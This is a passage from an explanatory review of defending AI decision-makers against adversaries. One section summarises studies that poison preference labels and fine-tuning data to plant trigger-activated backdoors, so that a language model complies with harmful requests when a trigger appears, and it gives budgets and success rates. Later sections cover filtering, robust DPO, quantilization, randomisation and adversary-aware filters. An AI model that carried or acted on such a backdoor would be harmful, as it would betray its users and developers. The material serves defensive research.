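Training settles where all the pushes balance. To make it settle on a chosen target, the attacker needs a set of flips that cancels the clean data's push at that target. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general, but its size has a simple lower limit. If no answer's feature vector is longer than 1, each flip shifts the push by at most 2β. An attacker who has to cancel a push of length 4 with β = 0.1 therefore needs at least 20 flips.

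The same geometry can rule out an attack. If the flips have weak effects in many different directions, no small set of them can add up to a large effect. Yang, Xu and Lai give conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can reach a particular target. These help a defender who is worried about a specific target, but the defender has to check the conditions again for every target.

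Researchers tested two search methods on small samples of 50 and 401 real preference comparisons. In a direct test of both methods on 50 labels, each found all seven flips of a planted attack. After retraining on the flipped data, the model was about 19 times as far from the clean model as from the attacker's target. But the researchers had built each target from a known set of flips, so a solution always existed. The tests show that an attacker can find a small attack efficiently, but not how often a small attack can reach a harmful target.

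### Poison in successive training stages

Most language models learn to imitate sample answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied attacks that poison both stages. They trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using 24,500 sample answers that included 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. The attack replaced some refusals with harmful answers to prompts containing a trigger, then flipped preference comparisons containing the same trigger. It counted as successful if the finished model complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present.

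Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, worked more than 90% of the time immediately after fine-tuning. Clean preference training then brought the success rate down to almost zero. The results were very different when the comparisons were poisoned too. These are the figures for the smallest model, trained with DPO:

| Refusals poisoned | Comparisons flipped | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
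| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that splitting a fixed budget between the stages works better than using it all on one. The two percentages refer to different datasets, so their sum is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Still, about 22 poisoned refusals more than made up for a third fewer flips.

The stages depended on each other even more when the researchers trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning. Flipping 5% of the reward model's training comparisons had almost no effect on its own, but the attack worked on the larger models when 2% of the refusals were also poisoned. The combined attack still failed on the smallest model. A developer who tested the two datasets separately could have judged both attacks harmless.

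A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model already shows occasionally. The poisoned refusals teach the harmful behaviour, and the poisoned reward model keeps later training from removing it. Duan, Yao and colleagues give the same explanation for one of their failures, in which the image generator almost never produced the cartoon style the poisoned reward model rewarded. This may also be why separating the two models' data helped in *Best-of-Venom*.

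The attacks combined much less well when each stage had its own trigger, as would happen with two attackers unaware of each other. With DPO, the later attack dominated when both triggers were present, while with a reward model neither trigger had much effect. The main danger is therefore one attacker who can poison both stages. In a test with three stages, clean DPO between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning largely suppressed the first attack, and the poisoned reward model did not restore it.

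### Rewards checked by rules

Developers can also reward a model for passing a fixed check, such as reaching the right answer to a mathematics problem. Sanderson and colleagues point out that this leaves no preference labels to poison. They credit this protection to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method that compares several answers to the same prompt. But the protection comes from the fixed check rather than GRPO, since Duan, Yao and colleagues successfully poisoned image generators that used GRPO with a learned reward model.

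A rule-based reward does not protect the rest of training. An attacker could still poison the sample answers used in fine-tuning, or supply problems with wrong answer keys. Abbas and colleagues describe experiments in which poisoning 0.1% of a model's initial training text had effects that survived later training on human preferences. Sanderson and colleagues also cite an attack on GRPO in which untrusted computers supplied some of the answers. Many qualities that developers want, such as tact, have no reliable rule to check them, so they will probably still need human or model judgements.

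### Filtering and reweighting comparisons

Duan, Yao and colleagues tested six statistical detectors for filtering out their poisoned pictures. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of clean pairs, the best detector caught 23.8% of the poisoned ones. On a dataset like theirs, it would discard more than 2,000 good comparisons to remove about 210 of 900 bad ones. Having people relabel the pairs would not help either, because the original labels were honest.

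Filtering the finished model's output worked well only when the attacker's concept was itself objectionable. One filter cut the share of pictures with unrequested blood from 62% to 4%, though it rejected three-quarters of all pictures for that concept. Neither of the two filters tested made much difference for the other five concepts, which included eyeglasses and strawberries.

Shi and colleagues used their safety features to clean data as well as to poison it. Removing the 4% of comparisons that scored lowest on these features raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2. They tested this on ordinary noisy data, not on an attack. In principle it should work well against their own attack, because flipping a comparison reverses the sign of its score, which would move the most damaging flips to the bottom of the ranking. But an attacker who knew about this defense could flip less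 extreme comparisons, and a defender with only the poisoned data might not find the right features.

According to *TraceGuard* (2026), which covers poisoned data more generally, the central difficulty of detection is that an attacker can design poison that lacks whatever feature a filter relies on. Earlier adaptive attacks have done this.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence that does not need to identify poisoned comparisons. It assumes that an attacker has flipped at most K labels and removes the K comparisons whose flips could do the most damage, whether or not they have been flipped. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight. The ranking of comparisons by potential damage depends on how much the two answers differ, not on which one won, so an attacker cannot change it by flipping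 labels. An attacker could change it by adding comparisons, which the defence does not cover.

The researchers tested it on 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the labels flipped, a deliberately extreme share. They measured how far the trained model ended up from one trained on clean data:

| Attack | Without removal | With removal |
|---|---|---|
| Flips the comparisons with the most potential effect | 0.155 | 0.018 |
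| Aims at a chosen target | 0.130 | 0.118 |

The figures for the second attack, both with and without removal, include an extra penalty that holds the model near its starting point. The first attack flips exactly the kind of comparison that the defence removes, which makes the first result less impressive. Against the targeted attack, removal reduced the distance by only about 9%. When the attacker flipped a smaller share of the labels, losing good data could do more harm than the attack. In the medicine example, a defence that removed all 40 comparisons about warnings would stop the attack, but the model would no longer learn that people want warnings.

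None of these experiments included an attacker who had adapted to the filter. Yang, Xu and Lai's mathematical guarantee does cover one, because it holds for every possible set of up to K flips. It limits how far the surviving flips can shift the average push to

Kδ / (N − K),

where N is the number of comparisons and δ is the largest effect that flipping any remaining comparison could have. An attacker who knew the defence would flip comparisons just below the cutoff. If K is 1% of the data, these flips could shift the average push by about 0.01δ. At the 30% used in the experiments, the limit is 0.43δ, which leaves the attacker a lot of room. The guarantee also applies only to the simple class of models and fails if the defender sets K too low.

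## Do caution, randomness or secrecy help without a model of the attacker?

An agent that cannot filter out bad data can still change how it uses its estimate. Without a theory of who is attacking or why, it can give more weight to bad outcomes, make some choices at random, or hide how it chooses. Caution gives a guarantee if one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Randomness works best when attackers have something to lose, and secrecy mostly makes an attack slower and less precise.

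### Choosing by the worst hypothesis

The most cautious rule ignores the average and ranks each option by its lowest value under any hypothesis. In the theatre example, the attacker's plan is worth −30 if the owner wants preservation, while the honest plan is worth 6 whatever the owner wants, so the assistant picks the honest plan. If one of the hypotheses is true, no option can turn out worse than its lowest value. The owner therefore gets at least 6 as long as the honest plan is available, even if the attacker knows the rule, the posterior and the owner's true wishes.

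The drawback of this guarantee is that the assistant also rejects good plans. A plan worth 20 for capacity, 20 for comfort and 5 for preservation averages 16.25, but the assistant chooses the honest plan, whose worst case is 6 rather than 5. Adding hypotheses makes this worse. Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.001 to the hypothesis that the owner hates all building work, under which every plan is worth about −50. This is now the worst case for every plan, so the assistant chooses between plans using only their values under that hypothesis.

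*Quantile Maximization* describes a family of milder rules that judge an option by a chosen quantile of its possible values. The lowest quantile gives the worst-case rule. An assistant using the 10% quantile would ignore the 0.001 hypothesis and still value the attacker's plan at −30. But an attacker could then make a plan arbitrarily bad under any hypotheses with a combined probability below 10%.

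The worst-case rule also needs the hypotheses to share both a unit and a zero point, while averaging needs only a shared unit. Adding 12 to every value in the garden table's tidiness column raises all the averages by 3 and leaves their order unchanged, but it switches the worst-case choice from mowing the paths to leaving the garden alone. The designer could set every hypothesis to zero at some agreed baseline, such as doing nothing.

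### Subtracting a penalty for disagreement

A compromise is to keep the average and subtract a penalty when the hypotheses disagree:

score(a) = E(a) − λ × SD(a),

where SD(a) is the standard deviation of the option's value across the hypotheses, weighted by the posterior, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The attacker's plan has an average of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 21.7. With λ = 0.1 it scores 5.3 and loses to the honest plan, which has no disagreement and keeps its 6. An attacker who knows λ can get around this by making the plan slightly less harmful. If the plan is worth −27 for preservation instead of −30, it scores 6.2 and wins.

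The next table shows how much different penalties limit such an attacker if no plan can be worth more than 20 under any hypothesis. The last column gives the score of the good plan that the worst-case rule rejected.

| λ | Lowest true value the attacker can get accepted | Score of the good plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −36 | 16.3 |
| 0.1 | −27.7 | 15.6 |
| 0.5 | −10.0 | 13.0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 9.8 |
| 1.73 | 6 | 5.0 |

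With λ = 1, the assistant still accepts the good plan, and the attacker can do only modest harm. With λ = 1.73, the penalty protects the owner as fully as the worst-case rule, but it also rejects the good plan. In general, a value with probability p can lie at most √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations below the average, so full protection requires a λ of that size. Here the true hypothesis has a weight of 0.25, so λ must be 1.73. If its weight were 0.01, the assistant would need a λ of almost 10, and with λ = 1 an attacker could still get a plan worth about −108 accepted.

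### Errors that caution misses

Neither caution nor a penalty for disagreement would have stopped the gardening firm, because both hypotheses left out its yearly fee. Both rules would have widened the lawn treatment's lead over mowing the paths. Caution would have raised the lead from 1.75 points, based on average values, to 3 points, because the treatment's lowest value is 7 and the paths' is 4. The penalty would have widened it because the hypotheses disagree less about the treatment than about the paths.

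In trained systems, an attacker can search for inputs that lower the disagreement, as the PGD+ attack did with Bayesian neural networks. Caution also allows a new kind of attack, in which a builder with a modest but certain plan could win by making the assistant unsure about a rival's better plan.

Adding hypotheses to cover every possible mistake in the estimate cannot work without some limit on the mistakes, as Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* If the true value could differ from the estimate in any way, every option would have the same unlimited worst case, and no strategy could guarantee a good result.

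### One inspector and two checks

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski argues that beating adversarial Goodhart seems to require randomness. This is a game theory problem, and players in games often do better with a mixed strategy, choosing between actions at random with set probabilities. An agent that always takes the option with the highest estimate never randomizes, except perhaps to break a tie.

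An inspection game shows why a mixed strategy can help. Suppose a builder can hide a defect in the theatre's roof or in its wiring, and the assistant can afford to inspect only one of them. The builder gains 1 by getting away with the defect and loses 2 if the assistant finds it. The table gives the builder's result:

| | Defect in the roof | Defect in the wiring | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
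| Assistant inspects the roof | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Assistant inspects the wiring | 1 | −2 | 0 |

If the assistant always inspects the roof, the builder will put the defect in the wiring. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between them, it finds the defect half the time, wherever the builder hides it. Cheating then brings the builder 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 on average, so the builder does better by working honestly.

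According to *Timely inspection and deterrence*, inspections deter a violation when the inspected party expects to gain less from it than from behaving legally. If the gain is g, the loss is l, and honest work brings nothing extra, the probability of detection must be greater than

g / (g + l),

which is one third in this example. An assistant that inspected the roof 70% of the time would check the wiring too seldom, and a builder who put the defect there would expect to gain 0.1. With four hiding places and one inspection, even a fair draw would find the defect only a quarter of the time, so cheating would pay.

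The assistant can publish the odds of its coin toss. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes how an inspector becomes the leader by announcing a strategy and committing to it. Only the result of the toss has to stay secret, and it can't leak early if the assistant tosses the coin after the builder has finished.

Deterrence fails when attackers have little to lose. A seller whose rewritten product description doesn't work can write another. If l is zero, no probability of detection below 1 is enough to deter an attacker. An attacker who fails half the time but can try ten times has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once.

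### Choosing between models at random

An agent can also pick at random which model judges an input. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied this for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. They proved that if the attacker faces even a small penalty for changing inputs, then for any fixed classifier, some random mixture does better. In their experiment, they trained a second network on attacks against the first and chose between the two at random for each picture. On CIFAR-10, the mixture was 55% accurate under attack, compared with 42% for a single network trained to resist attacks.

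In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) traced this kind of advantage to a weak test. The usual attack follows the slope of the networks' average loss. If one change to a picture would fool the first network and a different change would fool the second, following the average slope can produce a change between the two that fools neither. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack works on one network at a time and keeps each new change only if the mixture's accuracy doesn't rise. Against one pair of networks built with Pinot and colleagues' method, it cut accuracy from 61.1% to 40.7%, below the 45.7% that a single network scored. The mixture also did worse than the single network with the four other network designs they tried on CIFAR-10. In their closer tests of one pair, the best policy was to use the sturdier network every time.

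Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, showed when randomly choosing among classifiers helps. The mixture's error rate under attack is the average of its members' error rates under attack minus the "matching penny gap". This gap is the share of the mixture that an attacker can fool by targeting each member separately, minus the largest share the attacker can fool with a single input. If one input can fool every vulnerable member, the gap is zero and the mixture's error rate equals its members' average.

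The theatre assistant could mix in this way by drawing one hypothesis at random, according to the posterior probabilities, and choosing the plan that scores best under it. The attacker's plan scores best under both the capacity and comfort hypotheses, so it would be chosen 75% of the time. An owner who wanted preservation would get −21 on average, somewhat better than −30 but far below the 6 that the worst-case rule guarantees. If no plan could score best under both hypotheses, the attacker would target capacity, and its plan would be chosen only 40% of the time.

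Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also prove that, for any random mixture in a two-category problem, some fixed rule does at least as well. For a mixture of a few classifiers, that rule can be a weighted vote. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs examples with more than two categories in which randomness does better than any fixed rule. An agent choosing among many plans is probably closer to the multi-category case. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that when both sides can randomise, there is always a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain much by switching. But the proof doesn't provide a way to train the networks such a strategy would need.

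Adding random noise to the scores themselves is weaker still if the attacker can repeat queries. *ADS-C* (2026), which aims to stop outsiders from copying a classifier, notes that anyone can recover the clean answer by sending the same input many times and combining the replies. Its defence always distorts a given input in the same way, so repeated queries reveal nothing new. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) rejects a randomised version of its method, which would report one of two misleading losses, because an attacker could repeat a query until both had appeared and then follow the higher one. The paper says this would take five queries on average if the two losses were equally likely, but for independent draws the average is only three.

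### Quantilization

Quantilization combines randomness with caution. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The agent starts from a trusted base distribution, such as the actions people might take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its original probability.

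Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution. The actions that the agent keeps have a total probability of q, so it divides their probabilities by q to make them sum to one. All other actions drop to zero. The new probability Q(a) is therefore never more than γ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any harm that the estimate leaves out, with c(a) never negative. Adding up over all actions gives

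sum of Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of γ(a)c(a).

If an agent picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by estimated utility, its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of picking at random from the whole distribution. The bound is ten times for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%. It holds for any harm, including one that an attacker chose after learning q and the whole estimate.

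In *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment*, Demski describes picking at random from the top options as protection against an adversary with a limited power to deceive. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely options, and the adversary can inflate their estimates by 0.1 on average. It could spread this over many options or inflate a single one by 100. In the second case, an agent that maximises would choose the inflated option and could lose about 100. An agent that picks at random from the top 10% would choose it only 1% of the time and lose 1 on average. A commenter doubted that describing the possible adversaries is much easier than describing the possible utility functions. A limit on average deception is at least a single number, but the designer still has to justify it.

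The guarantee also depends on which way the estimate errs. Carey proves that quantilization gives the best worst-case result when the estimate can overrate options by any amount but underrate them only up to a limit. If it can also underrate them without limit, large hidden benefits elsewhere in the base distribution could mask large harms among the top options. In that case, only copying the whole base distribution keeps any guarantee.

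Carey tested quantilizers on a simulated car, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a flawed score. Agents trained to maximise the score exploited the flaw every time and did worse on the true goal than the quantilizers. The quantilizer that used the top 1% of human demonstrations did much better at hopping than an agent that imitated all of them, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. No attacker took part, so these results concern accidental flaws.

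MIRI warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the harm depends on a combination of choices, the factor of 1/q applies at every step, so two decisions with q at 10% can multiply the risk by 100. Suppose either of two pillars can safely be removed from the theatre, but removing both brings down the balcony. If each removal has a 1% probability in the base distribution, the two together have a 1 in 10,000 chance. A builder who made both proposals look excellent could raise this to 1 in 100. If the harms simply add up, the original bound still holds.

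### When the attacker supplies some of the options

The bound assumes that the attacker cannot influence the base distribution. An assistant that chooses among submitted plans may have no better distribution than the submissions themselves. If an attacker supplies 2% of the plans and makes them all score at the top, an assistant that picks at random from the top 10% will choose one of the attacker's plans 20% of the time. The bound still holds, because 20% is ten times 2%, the most it allows.

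A smaller q makes the assistant more selective among honest plans but also gives the attacker a larger share. Suppose the honest plans have accurate estimates, spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the attacker's plans are really worth −30:

| Fraction kept (q) | Attacker's share of choices | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 4.3 |
| 50% | 4% | 6.0 |
| 20% | 10% | 5.2 |
| 10% | 20% | 1.7 |
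| 5% | 40% | −6.1 |
| 2% | 100% | −30 |

Keeping the top 10% would have averaged 9.5 without the attacker. When the attacker is present, the best fraction to keep, q, is about 40%, but the assistant can work this out only if it knows roughly how many bad plans to expect and how bad they are.

The attacker can also submit more plans. If it raised its share of the distribution from 2% to 10%, an assistant with q at 10% would always choose one of the attacker's plans. Giving each supplier a fixed share, however many plans it submits, would prevent this as long as the attacker couldn't pose as several suppliers.

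### Keeping the estimate secret

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant advises hiding the proxy, for example by not telling employees which metrics their employer uses to evaluate them. An attacker who doesn't know what raises the score has to guess, and many of its guesses will waste effort. Garrabrant expects secrecy to help only against adversaries that are not superintelligent.

But an agent reveals something about its estimate every time it chooses. A builder who doesn't know how much weight the theatre assistant gives to preservation could offer a plan that wins only if the weight is below 0.5. The assistant's choice halves the range of possible weights, and ten well-chosen offers would narrow it to about 0.001. The builder may not need that precision, since the original plan works for any weight below 0.28. Secrecy also hurts honest suppliers, who cannot aim for what the owner wants if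 nobody tells them.

An attacker can also practise on a different model and hope that the attack transfers. *JevAdvBench* (2026) took questions altered to mislead a decision model called Jev and gave them to eight other models without searching for new attacks. The altered questions flipped between 34.0% and 51.7% of these models' correct decisions. Attacks that added misleading context, such as flawed reasoning, worked even better on five of the eight models than on Jev. Changes to wording and structure rarely transferred, flipping less than 13%. The model that was most consistent when questions were harmlessly reworded still lost 45.5% of its correct decisions. A developer who hid a model like these would therefore stop somewhat more than half of such attacks, though an attacker with several attempts would succeed more often.

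Attacks can also transfer between data sets, so hiding the test cases does not necessarily stop them. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) reports that attacks developed on one set of examples also inflated AI judges' scores on another, apparently because they exploited general weaknesses in the judges.

Pinot and colleagues show that an attack that works on every classifier is never the best attack on any one of them. Developers can also train models to have different weaknesses. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three networks trained in this way, and each was still about 87% accurate on pictures altered to fool one of the others. But when the attacker had all three networks and searched for changes that would fool them together, a random choice among them was only 14.9% accurate. A single input can therefore fool every model even when attacks on one model transfer weakly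 to the others. Secretly choosing a model from a known list gives much weaker protection than using a model that the attacker has never been able to copy or query.

Garrabrant also suggests a defence that needs no secrecy, which is to choose a very simple proxy and optimise it so hard that adversaries have no room to add anything of their own. For example, someone who wanted to reach Mars could ask for the fastest possible route. A plan that also built something dangerous along the way would take longer, so it wouldn't be chosen. Similarly, a garden owner who chose firms purely by total yearly cost would leave no room for a hidden fee, but might get a terrible gardener. Garrabrant does not recommend the Mars plan, because the fastest route might accelerate hard enough to kill the passengers.

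## What does modelling the adversary add?

Caution, randomness and secrecy apply equally to every proposer, so the agent loses good plans as well as bad ones. An agent that has some idea of who writes its options, and why, can be more selective. It can treat each offer as evidence about what is valuable, because an informed attacker's offers depend on what is actually valuable.

### The offer as evidence

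If an offer may depend on what is valuable, the agent should update on it before averaging, as it does on the rest of its data D. Bayes' rule weights each value hypothesis by how likely this offer would be if that hypothesis were true:

P(Uᵢ | D, offer) ∝ pᵢ × P(offer | Uᵢ, D).

In the theatre example, the plan to gut the building scored 7.5 against 6 for the honest plan, with a probability of 0.25 that the owner wants preservation. Suppose honest builders propose such a plan 5% of the time, whatever the owner wants, while an informed attacker proposes it exactly when the owner wants preservation. If 10% of offers come from attackers, the chance of seeing the plan is

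0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145 if the owner wants preservation, and

0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 if the owner wants capacity or comfort.

Multiplying by the old probabilities gives 0.25 × 0.145 = 0.03625 for preservation and 0.75 × 0.045 = 0.03375 for the other two together. After rescaling, preservation has a probability of about 0.52 and the plan is worth about −5.9, so the assistant rejects it.

The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of attackers. The last column applies it to the plan that the worst-case rule rejected, which is worth 20 for capacity, 20 for comfort and 5 for preservation.

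| Share of offers from attackers | Probability of preservation | Value of gutting the theatre | Value of the good plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 7.5 | 16.3 |
| 0.8% | 0.28 | 6.0 | 15.8 |
| 2% | 0.32 | 4.0 | 15.2 |
| 10% | 0.52 | −5.9 | 12.2 |
| 50% | 0.88 | −23.8 | 6.9 |
| 100% | 1 | −30 | 5 |

The honest plan becomes the better choice once the attackers' share reaches about 0.8%. Such a small share is enough because honest builders seldom propose gutting a theatre, so a few attackers can account for many of the proposals that reach owners who would hate them. If honest builders proposed gutting half the time, the attackers' share would have to reach about 7.7%.

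In the bottom row, the assistant believes that every proposer is an informed attacker, so it values each plan at its lowest value under any hypothesis. The worst-case rule therefore amounts to an extreme model of the attacker. An assistant that expects fewer attackers keeps most of the protection and still accepts the good plan, unless it believes that at least about two-thirds of offers come from attackers.

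The same reasoning rules out the two plans the attacker designed for owners who want capacity or comfort. With 10% attackers, those plans are worth about −3.2 and −4.7. But if a builder is known to propose gutting every theatre, the proposal reveals nothing about the owner, so the plan keeps its value of 7.5.

Reweighting the existing hypotheses would not have helped the garden assistant, because both left out the firm's yearly fee. It needed another hypothesis, that the offer carries a cost its value hypotheses omit. If such a cost would be 10 points, the lawn treatment has a lower expected utility than mowing the paths once the probability of a hidden cost is above 17.5%.

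### Adversarial risk analysis

The share of attackers in the theatre example was simply an assumption. Adversarial risk analysis is a method for working out such numbers. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, describe it in three steps, which the theatre assistant could follow like this:

1. Model the attacker's goals, knowledge and means. The assistant suspects that a rival theatre may secretly pay a builder to ruin the project. It thinks the payment could be anything from £0 to £50,000, with every amount equally likely. A builder who horrifies an owner loses £30,000 of future work. One builder in four has found out what the owner wants, and any builder can write any plan.
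2. Simulate attacks. The assistant draws many imaginary builders from these beliefs and works out what each would do. An attack pays only for an informed builder with an offer above £30,000. That is 40% of a quarter, or 10% of all builders.
3. Choose the action with the highest expected utility, averaging over the simulated attacks. This is the calculation in the table's 10% row, so the assistant picks the honest plan.

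The usual alternative is game theory. A standard analysis looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. The analyst normally assumes common knowledge, meaning that the players know each other's aims and beliefs, know that the others know them, and so on. Banks and colleagues object that attackers hide this information. They add that game-theoretic solutions tend to be pessimistic and expensive because they assume an opponent who always chooses the most damaging action. They also object that a game may have several equilibria, with no clear way to choose among them.

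Adversarial risk analysis analyses a conflict from one player's point of view, using only that player's beliefs. In 1982 Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey proposed putting probabilities on an opponent's moves, and the game theorist John Harsanyi criticised the idea the same year. Adversarial risk analysis adds a procedure for finding those probabilities.

In practice the two approaches overlap. Harsanyi had weakened the assumption of common knowledge by giving each player a private type, such as "bribed" or "honest", although all players still had to share the same prior over types. Banks and colleagues show that if the attacker sees the defender's choice before moving, the two approaches recommend the same action. Adversarial risk analysis is then a way to specify the types and their probabilities. If neither side sees the other's choice before moving, the recommendations can differ.

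In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues match these cases to how much the attacker knows about a learning system. A white-box attacker resembles a player who moves second after seeing everything, and a black-box attacker resembles one who moves without seeing anything. A gray-box attacker moves second, but the defender holds some private information.

### Spam filters that expect a reply

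The first tests of this approach were on spam. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled filtering as a game between a classifier and a spammer who edits messages to get past it. They started with naive Bayes, a standard filter that scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in ordinary mail, then adds up the scores.

The spammer in the model gains 20 points when a message gets through and loses 1 point for each word added. It looks for the smallest set of innocent words that will bring the message below the filter's threshold, and gives up if it would need too many. Because it adds no more words than it needs, its edited messages tend to score just below the threshold.

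The improved filter uses this prediction. When it sees a message x′, it works out which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ | spam, with attacker) = sum of P(x | spam) over every original x that the spammer would change into x′.

The theatre assistant did the same when it asked how likely an offer would be on each hypothesis. Dalvi and colleagues tested the filter on a mailing list's archive with 481 spam messages and 2,412 ordinary ones. In the version that made wrongly blocking a message ten times as costly as letting spam through, the results were:

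| Filter and attack | Spam missed | Ordinary mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, no attack | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, added words | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware filter, added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, synonyms swapped in | 408 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware filter, synonyms swapped in | 164 | 1 |

Adding words to spam messages got all of them past the ordinary filter. Modelling the attacker completely undid the damage and also kept some legitimate mail from being blocked. A spammer would hardly ever send an obviously spammy message unaltered, so a message that looks like plain spam is a little more likely to be legitimate.

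These figures show what a filter can do with a correct model of the attacker, because the spammer behaved just as the model predicted. The filter was given the spammer's costs and gains, and the spammer assumed it was facing an ordinary filter. Dalvi and colleagues admit that real opponents won't know each other's parameters, but think each side could guess them roughly.

*Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) replaces the known parameters with probability distributions over the spammer's gain, the cost of an edit, and the spammer's estimate of the chance of being caught. The filter simulates many spammers and uses the share that would turn x into x′ as the probability of that edit. On 4,601 emails, an attacker who could add one word to each spam message cut the ordinary filter's accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1%. The new filter was 91.9% accurate under attack, better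 than the ordinary filter without an attack. It blocked 1.9% of legitimate mail. The paper gives 68% for the ordinary filter, but that must be a misprint for 6.8%, the only figure that fits the reported accuracy.

The attack became highly effective on two of the three email collections with two added words. The adversary-aware filter in this test used a faster, approximate version of the calculation.

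| Collection | Spam missed, ordinary filter | Spam missed, adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| UCI Spambase | 60.1% | 18.7% |
| Enron-Spam | 100% | 30.5% |
| Ling-Spam | 100% | 5.7% |

The approximation was necessary because an attacker who can add or remove any of 54 words can produce 2⁵⁴, or about 18 quadrillion, versions of a message. Naveiro and colleagues therefore limited the attacker to adding one or two words and checked only a sample of the possible originals. In the one-word test, checking half of these originals typically halved the computing time and lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 90.5%.

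### The adversarial channel

In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce and colleagues extend the idea to Bayesian neural networks. They describe the attacker as a channel that receives a clean input x and passes on an altered input x′ with probability

P(x′ | x, w),

where w stands for the network's weights, since the attacker may know them. The channel can be plain random noise, a known attack with noise added, a mixture of several attacks, or a second neural network that learns to attack the first. It can be used in two ways.

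The first defence works during training. An ordinary Bayesian network gives more posterior weight to settings of w that make the correct label probable for each training input. The defended network instead averages the probability of the correct label over all the altered inputs the channel might produce, so settings that work only on clean inputs lose weight. Predictions after training are as fast as usual.

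The second defence works during use. The network trains normally, but for each input it receives, it averages its predictions over the clean inputs the attacker could have started from. One version keeps the posterior over w fixed. The other also gives more weight to the settings of w that best explain the received input, which is how the theatre assistant treated the offer. Arce and colleagues prove that defending during training and during use generally lead to different predictions, even with the same channel.

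Adversarial training, the most common defence for neural networks, turns out to be a limiting case of the first method. Suppose the channel always produces the single most damaging x′ within the attacker's limits, the prior is flat, and the developer keeps only the best-fitting w instead of a whole posterior. Training then looks for the w that minimises

sum over training examples of max L(f(x′, w), correct label),

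where the maximum is over the altered inputs x′ that the attacker could make. This is the standard formula for adversarial training. It models an attacker who is certain to attack, knows the network completely, and always finds the worst input.

The experiments used handwritten digits, and the attacker could change each picture by a total distance of 2. The log loss in the table is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct digit, so lower is better. A network that gave all ten digits equal probability would score 2.3.

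| Defence | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, PGD attack | Log loss, clean | Log loss, PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Conventional adversarial training | 87% | 14% | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| Training, one-step attacks plus noise | 96% | 67% | 0.37 | 3.56 |
| Training, mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Training, learned attacker | 96% | 60% | 0.38 | 4.64 |
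| During use, fixed posterior | 87% | 77% | 10.18 | 10.71 |
| During use, updated posterior | 89% | 81% | 3.46 | 4.10 |

Modelling the attacker clearly helped, and accounting for uncertainty about the attacker helped further. The method in the row for one-step attacks plus noise differs from conventional adversarial training mainly in the noise, but its accuracy under attack was 67% instead of 14%. This comparison probably overstates the advantage, because the conventional version trained only on one-step attacks, whereas developers who want strong protection usually train on attacks with many steps.

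Under attack, every defence had a worse log loss than assigning equal probability to all ten digits. The networks were usually right, but they were very confident when they were wrong. This is a problem for an agent that calculates expected utilities, because those calculations depend on accurate probabilities. Updating the posterior during use still gave much better probabilities than keeping it fixed.

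The training defences also worked on predictions of wine quality, the estimate the winery manipulated. The undefended network's typical error rose from 0.75 points to 22.47 under the worst attack, far more than the whole range of scores in the data. The typical error of a network trained against a learned attacker rose only from 0.79 to 0.96. The results were weaker on California house prices. Under the PGD attack, the network trained on a mixture of attacks had a typical error of 0.52, compared with 0.43 for the undefended network. The mixture helped only against PGD+, which also attacks the uncertainty.

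The two methods added very different amounts of computing time. On the digits, training on the mixture took about twice as long per step. The defence during use, with an updated posterior, took 2.47 seconds per picture instead of 1.6 milliseconds, about 1,500 times as long. On the wines, which have far fewer inputs, the defence during use took only about five times as long.

### The price of expecting the worst

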